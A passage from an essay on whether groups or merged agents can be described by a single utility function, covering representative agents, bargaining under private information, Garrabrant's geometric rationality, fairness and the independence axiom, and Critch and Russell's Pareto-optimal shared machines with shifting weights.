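Economists often model a whole population as a representative agent, an imaginary agent whose choices or preferences stand in for everyone's. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, trace the theory behind one version to William Gorman, who asked in 1953 when a population's total demand depends only on prices and total income, not on how that income is divided. When it does, moving a dollar from Alice to Bob leaves their combined purchases unchanged. This requires each person's spending on each good to rise with income in a straight line, with the same slope for everyone. Alice and Bob's slopes differ because she spends two thirds of any budget on peppers and he spends one third, so moving a dollar from her to him lowers the demand for peppers.

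Sandomirskiy (2023), in *Preference Aggregation*, uses a weaker definition, in which the representative agent's preferences may depend on how income is divided. A representative agent then exists for any population of people who, like Alice and Bob, would buy the same goods in the same proportions if they were richer. If Alice has a share s of the pair's wealth, the two of them together buy like one consumer with the utility function

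(1 + s) log P + (2 − s) log M,

where P and M are the total peppers and mushrooms. With 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms to start with, this consumer accepts Soares's original offer only if Alice's share is above about 60%. The same function describes an agent formed by merging the two with weights of s and 1 − s, provided that the merged agent can divide the goods as it likes.

So wealth acts as the weights, but in a market wealth keeps changing. If mushrooms become more expensive, whoever owns more of them gets richer, and the pair's combined tastes shift towards that person's. Insurance can prevent this shift. The economist Cochrane (2023) says that the crucial assumption behind a representative agent is that people can insure against every risk, including losing their jobs. In an answer close to Soares's, he says that without full insurance there is still a representative agent, but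 its utility also depends on how consumption is distributed.

Robert Wilson found in 1968 that some groups sharing risky profits can make choices without considering who owns what. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, restate his result in terms of risk tolerance. For a utility function u of wealth w, this is −u′(w)/u″(w), which is larger for people who mind risk less. If the members agree about probabilities and their risk tolerances are linear in wealth with the same slope, the group chooses among gambles like one person whose risk tolerance is the sum of theirs.

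For example, suppose Alice's risk tolerance is $10,000 and Bob's is $30,000, however rich either of them is. Apart from any fixed payment between them, they do best to split every gain and loss one to three. A coin toss that wins $11,500 or loses $8,500 is too risky for either of them alone, but they will take it together, and they can agree to it before settling the fixed payment.

Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that for every other group, from almost any starting point, there are pairs of gambles where the better one depends on how the members would divide it. There are also gambles that the group would reject however it divided them, although it would accept a lottery between them. It would accept the lottery because each gamble suits different members and randomising balances their interests, much as it did for Dai's paperclip and staple machines. A group that fixed its weights in advance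 would still maximise expected utility, but its choice of gamble could depend on those weights.

Jackson and Yariv's own theorems are about whether a representative agent can have the same kind of utility function as the people it represents. When people consume separately, this requires the weighted average of everyone's utilities to always equal the representative agent's utility for the average holding. Suppose two people have equal weights, and each one's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they have. If one has four cakes and the other has none, their average utility is 1. If they have two each, it is about 1.41. The average holding is two cakes in both cases, so no function of that average can equal both values. Jackson and Yariv prove that only linear utilities meet this requirement.

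This has little bearing on mergers, because the condition has to hold for every possible division of the cake, whereas a merged agent that controls the division only has to evaluate the divisions it would choose.

When everyone shares the same goods, the restriction is weaker but still excludes most of the functions economists use. For example, people with constant relative risk aversion have an attitude to gambling a given percentage of a reward that doesn't change with the size of the reward. If two such people have levels of 0.2 and 0.8, the equally weighted sum of their utilities has a level of 0.5 at a reward of 1 and about 0.24 at a reward of 100. The sum is a valid utility function, but its relative risk aversion isn't constant.

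The dialogue refers readers to the literature on non-existent representative agents for examples that don't rely on unequal wealth. Jackson and Yariv's theorems can't settle whether a market has any utility function. Jackson and Yariv also mention an older result that bears on the question more directly, the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem. Total demand can violate the weak axiom of revealed preference even if each person's demand is consistent. (Under this axiom, a buyer who picks one bundle when a second is affordable never picks the second when the first is affordable.) But this result is about total demand, so Soares's first answer applies to it too.

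### Two refused trades and a side payment

Wentworth's rejoinder was that a market passes up gains even if we keep track of who gets what. Consider two trades:

- Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms.
- Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms.

Suppose Alice and Bob are offered two trades. In the first, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, even though accepting both would leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob where he started. A merged agent would accept at least one of the trades, as long as they are small relative to what Alice and Bob already own. If it refuses the first because one of Alice's peppers matters more to it than two of Bob's mushrooms, it will accept the second, because three of her peppers matter even more.

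Soares replied that real traders would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each one pepper better off. Any payment of up to two peppers would leave neither worse off. Soares agreed that the utility functions alone don't determine the amount, and said that we also need to know what each trader considers fair. One candidate he mentioned is the deal halfway between each party's best and worst, which here is a payment of one pepper.

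Wentworth pointed out that this requires side deals at prices other than the market's. Soares expected traders to fight for such deals, and thought that sufficiently rational traders could sometimes do without them. Suppose Alice and Bob know that they will face one of two offers with equal probability: either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. If they agree to accept whichever offer comes, each gains $499,999.50 on average. The agreement resembles the pizza contract, in which each friend waived a veto, and it likewise depends on the loser keeping the promise.

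Wentworth conceded much of this, but noted that no such argument will get the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, with each other. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses. A reader of the dialogue wondered how much coordination a system would need to never refuse free money. If an offer lasts only a few seconds, perhaps only a system small enough for signals to cross it in that time could always respond.

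### When traders hide what they want

Soares asked why either trader would settle for less than they could get. One reason is that neither may know what the other would accept. His two trades avoid this problem because anyone can see that they add up to two extra peppers. In most deals, the size of the gain depends on how much each side wants the goods, and both sides have a reason to hide that while haggling.

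Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this can make some waste unavoidable. Suppose Alice owns a truffle that Bob might buy. Each knows what it is worth to them in money, but knows only the probabilities of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, and neither trader minds risk. Ideally, their procedure for making a deal would have four properties:

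- It is efficient, so Bob gets the truffle if he values it more than Alice does, and otherwise she keeps it.
- It is incentive-compatible, so each does best by reporting honestly if the other is honest.
- It is voluntary, so neither expects to lose by taking part, whatever the truffle is worth to them.
- It needs no money from outside.

The theorem is that no procedure has all four properties if the traders' ranges of possible values overlap and neither range has gaps. This covers every form of haggling, because we can replace any way of bargaining with a broker who asks both traders for their values, works out how they would have bargained, and imposes the result. If neither trader could have gained by bargaining differently, neither can gain by lying to the broker.

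Suppose, for example, that the truffle is worth 0.4 to Alice and 0.6 to Bob. If Bob's price depends on what he reports, he will understate his value. The broker can prevent this by charging him the lowest value he could have reported and still got the truffle, which is Alice's 0.4. For the same reason, the broker has to pay Alice the highest value she could have reported and still sold it, which is Bob's 0.6. That leaves the broker 0.2 short, which is the entire gain from the trade. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure with the first three properties needs a smaller subsidy.

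Without a subsidy, the procedure with the highest expected total gain transfers the truffle only if Bob's value exceeds Alice's by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this. Alice and Bob each name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if Bob's price is at least as high as Alice's. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which Alice asks for 1/4 plus two thirds of her value, and Bob offers 1/12 plus two thirds of his. If Alice values the truffle at 0.4 and Bob values it at 0.6, she asks for about 0.52 and he offers about 0.48, so they don't trade.

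The traders gain 9/64 on average, compared with 1/6 if they made every worthwhile trade, so they realise about 84% of the possible gains. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones. A broker who controlled the deal and wanted to maximise profit would allow a trade only when the values differ by at least 1/2. This would realise only half of the possible gains, and the broker would keep half of the realised gains.

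Two subagents that can hide what they want and walk away will sometimes miss deals that would help both, however clever they are. Bob could make more deals by offering more, but he would also pay more in the deals he would have made anyway.

The theorem does not apply in several cases. If everyone knows that Bob values the truffle above some price and Alice values it below that price, they can trade at that price. A fixed price can also work if only a few values are possible. Suppose the truffle is worth either 1 or 4 to Alice and either 0 or 3 to Bob. At a price of 2, they trade whenever Bob values it more than Alice does. Subagents that could prove what they want, perhaps by letting others inspect them, wouldn't need an incentive to be honest.

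Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed procedures that are efficient, incentive-compatible and need no subsidy, but someone who already knows their value may expect to lose by taking part. Subagents could use such a procedure if they committed to it before learning what they would want, as Alice and Bob did when they merged before learning the price of cake. It could also work for parts of one person that cannot leave, though some might do worse than they would without a deal.

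We could still describe Alice and Bob as a single agent that chooses procedures, because naming prices and trading at the midpoint has the highest expected total gain of any procedure both would accept. But that agent doesn't maximise a weighted sum when it allocates the truffle. If Alice values the truffle at 0.4 and Bob values it at 0.6, the agent leaves it with Alice, although selling it for 0.5 would make both of them better off by 0.1.

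## A couple waiting for a job offer: whether a merged agent may care about fairness between its parts

Alice and Bob the traders missed some good deals because each could hide what the truffle was worth. A married couple who keep no secrets may still have no shared utility function if they want to be fair to each other. In 2022 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, used such a couple to argue that a rational agent can violate the independence axiom.

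In his example, Alice and Bob are choosing a city to live in for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob may also get a job in California. They will hear next week, and they put the chance of an offer at 80%. Bob would much rather live in California than in Atlanta or Boston, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston, so they will go if he gets the offer. If he doesn't, they plan to move to Atlanta. They think Alice should have her way then, because Bob had a good chance of getting what he most wanted.

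The plan violates independence. The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but mixing the same 80% chance of California into both options reverses their preference.

### Multiplying expected utilities

Garrabrant calls an agent geometrically rational if it ranks lotteries by a weighted product of its subagents' expected utilities. For two subagents, the product is

E(u₁)^w₁ × E(u₂)^w₂,

where E(u) is a subagent's expected utility, which can't be negative, and the weights w add up to 1. This is a weighted geometric mean, and it is also what Nash's bargaining solution maximises when both disagreement utilities are 0. An expected-utility maximiser is the special case in which one utility function has all the weight.

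Garrabrant gives no figures for the couple, so the following utilities are invented:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

With equal weights, we can simply multiply the two expected utilities:

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Boston | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.295 |
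| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.258 |

Boston wins when California is not an option, but Atlanta wins as the fallback when it is. A weighted sum with fixed weights can't produce this reversal. Choosing Boston over Atlanta lowers Alice's utility by 0.3 and raises Bob's by 0.2, so a weighted sum favours Boston only if Bob's weight is more than one and a half times Alice's. An 80% chance of California adds the same amount to both totals and shrinks their difference to a fifth, but it can't change which total is larger.

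For small changes, the product behaves like a weighted sum in which each spouse's weight is the other's expected utility. When Bob's expected utility is 0.82 and Alice's is 0.36, a small gain for Alice raises the product more than twice as much as an equal gain for Bob. With the utilities in this example, Atlanta is the better fallback whenever the chance of an offer is above one ninth but below one.

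A geometrically rational agent can also prefer a lottery to each of its outcomes, as Dai's paperclip and staple machines did. Without California, a one-in-four chance of Atlanta and a three-in-four chance of Boston gives a product of about 0.094, which is higher than the product for either city with certainty.

As with Nash's solution, the couple don't need a common unit, but they need to agree on what counts as zero. Subtracting 0.2 from all of Alice's utilities doesn't change her preferences, but it makes Atlanta beat Boston by 0.04 to 0.03 even without California. Garrabrant suggests that some default state of the world might set the zeros, which brings back the difficulty of finding a disagreement point for parties that can't separate.

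He also argues for using the product. If we rescale everyone's utilities so that the plan with the highest product gives each person exactly 1, no available plan or lottery has a higher total, and none gives everyone more than 1. So someone who wanted the highest total and someone who wanted to help the worst off could both choose this plan. For the couple, we divide Alice's utilities by 0.36 and Bob's by 0.82. With Boston as the fallback, they would then get about 0.83 and 1.05, which is a lower total and a worse result for Alice. However, the scale depends on the available options, so the couple would need a new one whenever the options changed.

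Garrabrant would add up the utilities within a group of goals that don't need to be fair to each other, and multiply only between groups. If ten subagents each wanted a different action and cared about nothing else, maximizing a product of all their utilities with equal weights would give each action a one in ten chance, so the agent would never really pursue any goal.

### Fairness before and after the toss

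The economist Peter Diamond raised the same objection to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) retells his example, in which a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people and is indifferent about which of them gets it. By independence, it must also be indifferent between giving the good to the first person outright and tossing a coin for it. Many people would say the coin is better because it gives both of them a chance.

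*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a version of this problem in which a parent has one treat and two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose.

This is a different complaint from the one about Ann and Bob's fruit. There, both people had the same chances under either lottery, and the critic wanted them to end up equal. In Diamond's example, one person always ends up with nothing, and what the coin equalises is their prospects beforehand. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish judging by people's preferences before uncertainty is resolved (ex ante) from judging by them afterwards (ex post). Three policies for the parent show the difference, if a treat is worth 1 to each child and no treat is worth 0:

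| Policy | Sum of expected utilities | Product of expected utilities | Expected product of final utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to the older child | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for the treat | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Toss a coin: a treat each, or none | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The sum is the same for all three. Garrabrant's product is higher when the children have equal chances, but it doesn't depend on whether they end up equal. A parent who averaged the product of the children's final utilities would care only about outcomes. That parent satisfies independence, since each outcome has a fixed value, but would choose a 45% chance that both children get a treat over a coin toss for one treat. Both children would prefer the toss, which gives each of them a 50% chance.

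*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns that an AI with an added term for equality might make a choice that all of humanity disagrees with. The warning applies to the parent who averages final products, but not to Garrabrant's rule in a single choice, because anything that raises both expected utilities raises their product. By Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum can respect both the members' shared preferences over lotteries and independence, so the couple give up independence to respect their shared preferences.

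Epstein and Segal show what can replace independence. They keep the Pareto condition and continuity, and add two conditions:

- If the group is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't matter which of them gets a one third chance and which gets two thirds. (Independence implies this, but also implies much more.)
- If the group is indifferent between two lotteries and its members disagree about them, it prefers an even toss between the two to either one.

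They prove that such a group must rank lotteries by a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities. For two members who count equally, one family of these functions is

A(E(u₁)² + E(u₂)²) + 2E(u₁)E(u₂),

where A is at least 0 and less than 1. At 0 this ranks lotteries as Garrabrant's product does, and as A approaches 1 it approaches the plain sum. With the utilities above, Alice and Bob switch from Boston to Atlanta if A is below about 0.32. So the switch requires a fairly strong concern for fairness, and a couple with a weaker one would choose Atlanta from the start. Garrabrant's rule fits the theorem only in the case of two equal members. With unequal weights, or with three members, the product is no longer quadratic.

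A coin toss can also guard against partiality. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. Epstein and Segal quote the judge at his trial, who thought the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because no other method prevents partiality. An expected-utility maximiser can accept this reason, because partiality affects who is thrown overboard.

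### Whether to toss again

One objection to Diamond is that the parent would have to keep tossing the coin forever. If a coin toss is better than giving the treat to the older child, and the coin picks the older child, the parent seems to have the same reason to toss again. Epstein and Segal answer that the children's claims were equal before the toss but not after it, because the younger child has had a fair chance and lost.

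In a 1975 reply to his critics, Harsanyi also argued that artificial lotteries are superfluous because "the great biological lottery produced by nature" has already taken place. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer, and whether valuing equal chances so highly would mean redistributing people's genes at random. Epstein and Segal think their rule handles this better than a weighted sum does. Under their rule, a second draw adds nothing and may make things worse, because everyone, seen from before birth, had a chance at the best genes. A sum with equal weights has the same value with or without a second draw. Its value would also stay the same if randomly selected healthy people were forced to swap organs with the sick, provided surgeons could do this without cost or risk.

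This answer works only if people's past chances affect their present claims. Epstein and Segal give an example with two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The group maximises the product of the two people's expected utilities.

The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. The winner gets 12 and the loser 2, so each expects 7 and the product is 49. But suppose the group forgets about the toss once it is over. Keeping to the plan now has a product of 12 × 2 = 24, while giving both units of money to the loser has one of 10 × 3 = 30, so the group changes its plan.

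A group that still counts the branch in which the coin landed the other way carries out its plan. Giving the loser all the money in this branch alone would make the winner's expected utility 6 and the loser's 7.5, as calculated from before the toss. Their product is 45, which is less than the plan's 49. For the same reason, the parent should not toss again.

### Paying for Boston

Garrabrant's couple face the same temptation. Suppose they have chosen "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" over "California if possible, otherwise Boston", and Bob doesn't get the offer. They can now switch to Boston for a penny. If they compare only the two remaining cities, Boston scores 0.09 and Atlanta 0.06, so they pay. If they had also paid a penny earlier to change their fallback from Boston to Atlanta, they would have paid twice to end up with their original plan.

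Garrabrant replies that the couple wouldn't take the offer. They are happy to move to Atlanta because they still care about the possible worlds in which Bob got the job. He calls this being updateless. In a comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes, he says that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that after an observation you "stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". The couple reject this assumption, which is the second condition in Hammond's proof of independence.

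The couple could try to avoid the trap by predicting their own behaviour, which *On The Independence Axiom* calls sophisticated choice. They would foresee that they will switch to Boston if the offer falls through, so they would treat Atlanta as unavailable and settle for a product of 0.258. Nobody could surprise them, but they would pay in advance to have Boston removed as an option. Elliott Thornley pointed out in response to the essay that this still counts as a money pump on the usual definition, because they would be paying for something they could have had for free.

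So the couple have to be resolute, which means choosing a plan and carrying it out even if another option later looks better. Gustafsson (2022) defends both independence and completeness in a book on money pumps, and devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice. Bob would still be happier in Boston, so the reply also assumes that the couple's plan binds him.

### A plan that is worse for everyone

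An agent that isn't resolute can do worse than lose a few pennies. In the example with health and money, suppose the group always gives all the money to whoever lost the toss. Each person then has an even chance of 10 or 3, and so expects 6.5 instead of the 7 expected under the original plan. Each choice increased the product at the time, but together the choices reduced both people's prospects.

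Gustafsson (2022), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, proves that this happens under every ex-ante prioritarian rule. Prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. The ex-ante version applies a function that rises more and more slowly to each person's expected well-being, then adds up the results. The product rule with equal weights has this form, since maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of its factors. For every such function, Gustafsson constructs a coin toss followed by a choice between equal shares and a larger but unequal total. If people apply the rule only to what is still possible, they choose the equal shares however the coin lands, although before the toss everyone would have expected more from a plan of always choosing the unequal ones.

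A resolute version of the rule avoids this because it evaluates whole plans from a fixed starting point. Gustafsson objects that no starting point is special. If each person starts from the first choice they ever face, two people who choose at different times can still produce a plan that is worse for both. If everyone starts from the beginning of time, the rule must assign an expected well-being to people who might never have existed. Epstein and Segal also leave the starting time open, although their answer about genes relies on starting before birth.

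This is less of a problem for a merger, because the subagents can start from the date of their agreement. They weren't bound to be fair to each other before then. But Garrabrant wants the rule to apply more widely. He says that if a seemingly certain offer had disappeared overnight, before the couple had discussed Atlanta and Boston, they might follow the plan they would have made if they had thought about it. They then have to decide when they would have made it. Suppose they would have named a single fallback city, and the chance of an offer was 5% a year ago and 80% last week. They would have named Boston a year ago but Atlanta last week. A person whose subagents never made an agreement has this problem with every decision.

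Gustafsson also objects that a resolute prioritarian sometimes knowingly favours the better off. In the example with health and money, the group gives a unit of money to the person who already has the health, rather than to the one who lost. This is awkward for someone who adopted the rule only to help the worse off, but less so for two people who wanted a fair deal, because the loser accepted the risk for a better prospect.

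### Writing the offer into the outcomes

Defenders of independence can say that "Atlanta after a good chance of California" and "Atlanta with no such chance" are different outcomes. The couple can then rank the first above Boston and the second below it without violating independence. One commenter on Garrabrant's argument proposed a merged agent that uses Bob's utilities if the offer comes and Alice's if it doesn't. This agent does what the couple planned, and it has an ordinary utility function over outcomes that include whether the offer came.

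But this agent matches only this one plan. If the chance of an offer had been 5%, the couple would have wanted Boston as their fallback, but the agent would still choose Atlanta, because its utilities depend on whether the offer came and not on how likely it was. To match the couple in general, the outcomes would have to include the probabilities. That would make almost any behaviour fit the axiom, as redescribing the outcomes in Allais's choices would.

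The proposed agent also cares about something neither spouse does. Suppose the chance of an offer is 50%, and compare two plans that don't involve California. The first is Atlanta after an offer and Boston after none, and the second is the reverse. Alice and Bob are each indifferent, because both plans give them an even chance of each city. The agent's expected utility is 0.2 for the first plan and 0.45 for the second, so it violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition, like the agent that preferred paperclips after heads.

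Redescription is more convincing when the subagents care how the decision was made. If the children want to know that their parent has no favourite, a treat awarded by coin toss is a better outcome for both of them than the same treat awarded by the parent's choice. A weighted sum of their utilities will then favour the toss, even if the parent has no separate preference for fairness. A commenter tested this idea by replacing the children with two equally good shells on a beach, only one of which will fit in the collector's bag. Nobody would think it important to toss a coin between the shells. This suggests that much of the intuition behind Machina's example comes from what the children would feel, though it doesn't explain away the view that each child is owed a chance.

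Another defence, which *On The Independence Axiom* attributes to a 2010 post, is that the parent's preference for the toss is too weak to matter. A parent may like tossing a coin but be unwilling to accept even a slightly lower chance of anything important to do it. That may be true of a treat, but Alice and Bob, with the utilities above, would accept a fall in the chance of the job from 80% to about 55% rather than have Boston as their fallback.

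### Compensating Alice

If the offer falls through, they could also move to Boston as Bob wants, and he could make it up to Alice in some other way. Another commenter argued that this kind of insurance would leave them both better off than choosing the city based on fairness.

Whether both can be better off in Boston depends on how much Alice gains from what Bob gives up. Boston is worth 0.2 more than Atlanta to Bob and 0.3 less to Alice. If each 0.1 he gives up is worth only 0.1 to her, he would have to give up 0.3 to make up her loss, which is more than he gains from Boston. But suppose each 0.1 he gives up is worth 0.2 to her, perhaps because he takes over chores that she hates and he doesn't much mind. If he gives up 0.175, Alice gets 0.65 in Boston and Bob gets 0.125, which is better for both than Atlanta.

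Garrabrant agrees that if the couple can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should choose the option with the highest total utility at that rate and use transfers to make the outcome fair. Their choice of city then no longer depends on the chance of California, so it no longer violates independence. But he deliberately chose a large decision, so that Bob would have no efficient way to compensate Alice for spending the rest of her life in the wrong city. The reply works for small matters and for things that money can buy. A merged agent's subagents may have nothing to transfer if they want things that neither can give the other.

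### Calling the rule a procedure

Garrabrant replied to the insurance argument that he was talking about the couple's preferences, not either spouse's. He asked whether the commenter thought that Bob could have preferences but the couple couldn't, and if so, why. The commenter answered that rules for group decisions don't behave like preferences. A couple can have good reasons to follow a rule that no rational individual would follow, but that rule is a procedure for making joint decisions, like a voting system, not a preference. On this view, the couple don't violate independence, because independence is a condition on preferences. Garrabrant's "geometric rationality" would then be just Nash bargaining under a name that makes it sound like a rival theory of rationality.

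This is easy to accept for a married couple, because Alice and Bob each have a utility function and nobody needs to say that the marriage has one as well. It is harder to accept when the conflict is inside one person. Garrabrant believes it makes sense for a person to treat their conflicting desires the way the couple treat each other. If Bob uses the same rule to divide his life fairly between ambition and family, then by the commenter's standard he too has a procedure and no preferences of his own.

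Anyone who replies that Bob ought to have a utility function, even if he doesn't, needs an argument for independence, and changing the name doesn't provide one. The new name doesn't help predict the couple's choices either. An observer who saw them choose Boston and inferred fixed weights would wrongly expect Boston to be their fallback too, whether the couple were following a preference or a procedure.

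## Partners with different forecasts or different patience: why the weights move

The couple waiting for a job offer agreed that it had an 80% chance of coming. Partners often disagree about such probabilities, and they can also disagree about how much next year matters compared with this year. Either disagreement gives them a reason to reject a merged agent with fixed weights, even if each has an ordinary utility function and neither cares about fairness.

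### Two owners of one machine

Suppose Alice and Bob own a machine that can work for ten hours tomorrow, and they must divide the hours between her jobs and his. Each one's utility is the logarithm of the hours their own jobs get. Rain doesn't affect any of the jobs, but Alice thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 and Bob thinks it is 0.2.

A merged agent that gives their utilities equal weights assigns five hours to each of them whatever the weather. Both would prefer a plan that gives Alice most of the hours if it rains and Bob most of them if it doesn't, because each expects the weather that favours them. We can find the best such plan by applying the frontier argument to whole plans. Each owner judges a plan by their own probabilities, so with equal starting weights the machine should maximise

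½[0.9 A(rain) + 0.1 A(dry)] + ½[0.2 B(rain) + 0.8 B(dry)],

where A(rain) is Alice's utility from the hours she gets if it rains, and so on. Collecting the terms for each kind of weather gives

[0.45 A(rain) + 0.10 B(rain)] + [0.05 A(dry) + 0.40 B(dry)].

What the machine does in the rain affects only the first bracket. So if it rains, the machine should maximise a weighted sum with weights of 0.45 and 0.10, or about 0.82 and 0.18 if we make them add up to 1. If it stays dry, the weights are about 0.11 and 0.89. With logarithmic utilities, the best division is proportional to the weights:

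| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Hours if it rains | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Hours if it stays dry | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Guaranteed hours that the owner would consider equally good | 6.7 | 6.5 |

The last row adds up to 13.2 hours, although the machine works for only ten, because the plan is a bet that each owner expects to win.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved a general version of this result for a machine that makes a series of observations and decisions. Its policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, it does two things at every step:

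- It uses each owner's own beliefs to estimate how good an action is for that owner.
- It multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability which that owner gave to everything the machine has observed so far.

If the owners have the same beliefs, the machine multiplies all their weights by the same number, so the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

The weights can move quickly. If Alice and Bob repeat their forecasts every day, treat the days as independent, and see rain five days in a row, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes 4.5⁵, or about 1,845 to 1. Before they see the next day's weather, Bob's share of the next ten hours is about 20 seconds.

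In Critch and Russell's example, a machine divides a cake between its two owners, Alice and Bob, who don't care what colour it is. Half the cake is worth 20 to either of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Under a plan that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 if they share. Fixed weights can't produce this plan. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the machine always cuts the cake in half, and if her weight is outside that range, the same person always gets the whole cake. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie and the machine could use the colour to choose between them, but the owner with the smaller weight would still expect at most 20.

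### Why one forecast is not enough

If Alice and Bob merged their beliefs to keep their weights fixed, they would lose the plan they both prefer. Suppose they averaged their forecasts to get a 0.55 chance of rain and had the machine maximise the expected sum of their utilities. Hours are worth the same to them in any weather, so the machine would choose the same division whether or not it rained. Changing the forecast to 0.3 or 0.8 wouldn't alter that.

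In 1979 the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that no rule that merges beliefs and utilities separately can always respect unanimous preferences, keep any forecast that all the members share, and avoid making one member a dictator. Philippe Mongin proved a related result in 1995 about groups that satisfy the axioms of expected utility with a single set of beliefs. If the members' beliefs and utilities differ enough, such a group can respect their unanimous preferences only by adopting the beliefs and utility function of one member.

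Critch and Russell's machine avoids this because it doesn't keep beliefs and utilities separate. We can describe it as an expected-utility maximiser that believes the chance of rain is 0.55 and gives Alice a weight of 0.82 if it rains and 0.11 if it's dry. We could also say it believes the chance is 0.9 and scale down its utilities for rainy outcomes to compensate. Its choices depend only on the products of the probabilities and the utilities, so we can't tell from them what it believes about rain.

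*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes a third possibility, in which the machine acts as if a hidden coin toss had settled both how the world works and whose utility function is correct. Either Alice is right about the weather and her utilities should be maximised, or the same is true of Bob. Every observation is then evidence about how the coin landed. Critch calls the coin a fiction and says mixing facts and values in this way is often considered a mistake. But he suggests that a person who acts roughly like this might feel they were finding the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

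For example, suppose the would-be clarinettist's security subagent predicts that orchestras will close and her music subagent predicts that they will thrive. If orchestras thrive, the music subagent gains weight in future decisions, including ones that have nothing to do with orchestras. She might feel she had discovered that music matters more than security, although she had learned only that one subagent was better at forecasting.

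### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler argued in 2004 that a group should sometimes ignore its members' unanimous preferences. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel because each is confident that he will win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 1 to each man, losing is worth −4 and not fighting is worth 0. If each thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, each expects a utility of 0.5 from the duel. But they can't both be right. Under any single forecast in which one of them wins, their expected utilities add up to −3, so at least one of them would be better off not fighting.

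Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed requiring a group to respect its members' shared preferences only when the members also agree about the relevant probabilities. They proved that the group's utility function is then a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and its beliefs are a weighted average of the members' beliefs. The group can again merge utilities and beliefs separately, but it no longer has to accept the plan for the machine.

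In later work with Larry Samuelson, Gilboa and Schmeidler suggested checking whether everyone would gain under some single forecast. Compared with five guaranteed hours, Alice gains only if the chance of rain is above about 0.75, and Bob gains only if it is below about 0.36. No forecast satisfies both conditions, so the plan fails the test, as the duel does.

A government choosing a policy for people with conflicting beliefs has good reason to apply this test, because without it the government could adopt a policy that everyone supports but that no consistent view of the facts recommends. But Alice and Bob are deciding whether to merge at all, and for a voluntary merger, honouring the bet is the better rule. Alice has no reason to give up hours for the sake of a forecast she thinks is wrong. If the machine doesn't settle their disagreement, they can still bet money on the weather. Critch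 and Russell want shared machines to be attractive to owners, partly because they hope rival nations will share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build separate ones.

This defence works only if the owners still disagree after discussing their forecasts. Critch and Russell assume that each owner knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to revise their own forecast. The duellists should doubt their forecasts when they learn that each claims a 90% chance of winning. If Bob has seen a weather report that Alice hasn't, she should want to know what was in it, and Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange. Bets between parts of one person are harder to defend, because the parts usually have access to the same evidence and the person could settle on a single forecast of rain instead.

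The owners also have to report their forecasts honestly. Suppose their starting weights are fixed and equal, Bob is honest, and the machine accepts whatever forecast Alice reports. She does best by reporting a 72% chance of rain instead of 90%. This lowers her share in the rain from 8.2 hours to 7.8, but raises her share in dry weather from 1.1 to 2.6. By her real forecast, the plan's value to her rises from 6.7 guaranteed hours to 7.0, while its value to Bob falls from 6.5 to 5.8. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems his framework leaves open. Another is the choice of starting weights, since a machine that ignores Bob completely can also be Pareto-optimal.

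### A patient partner and an impatient one

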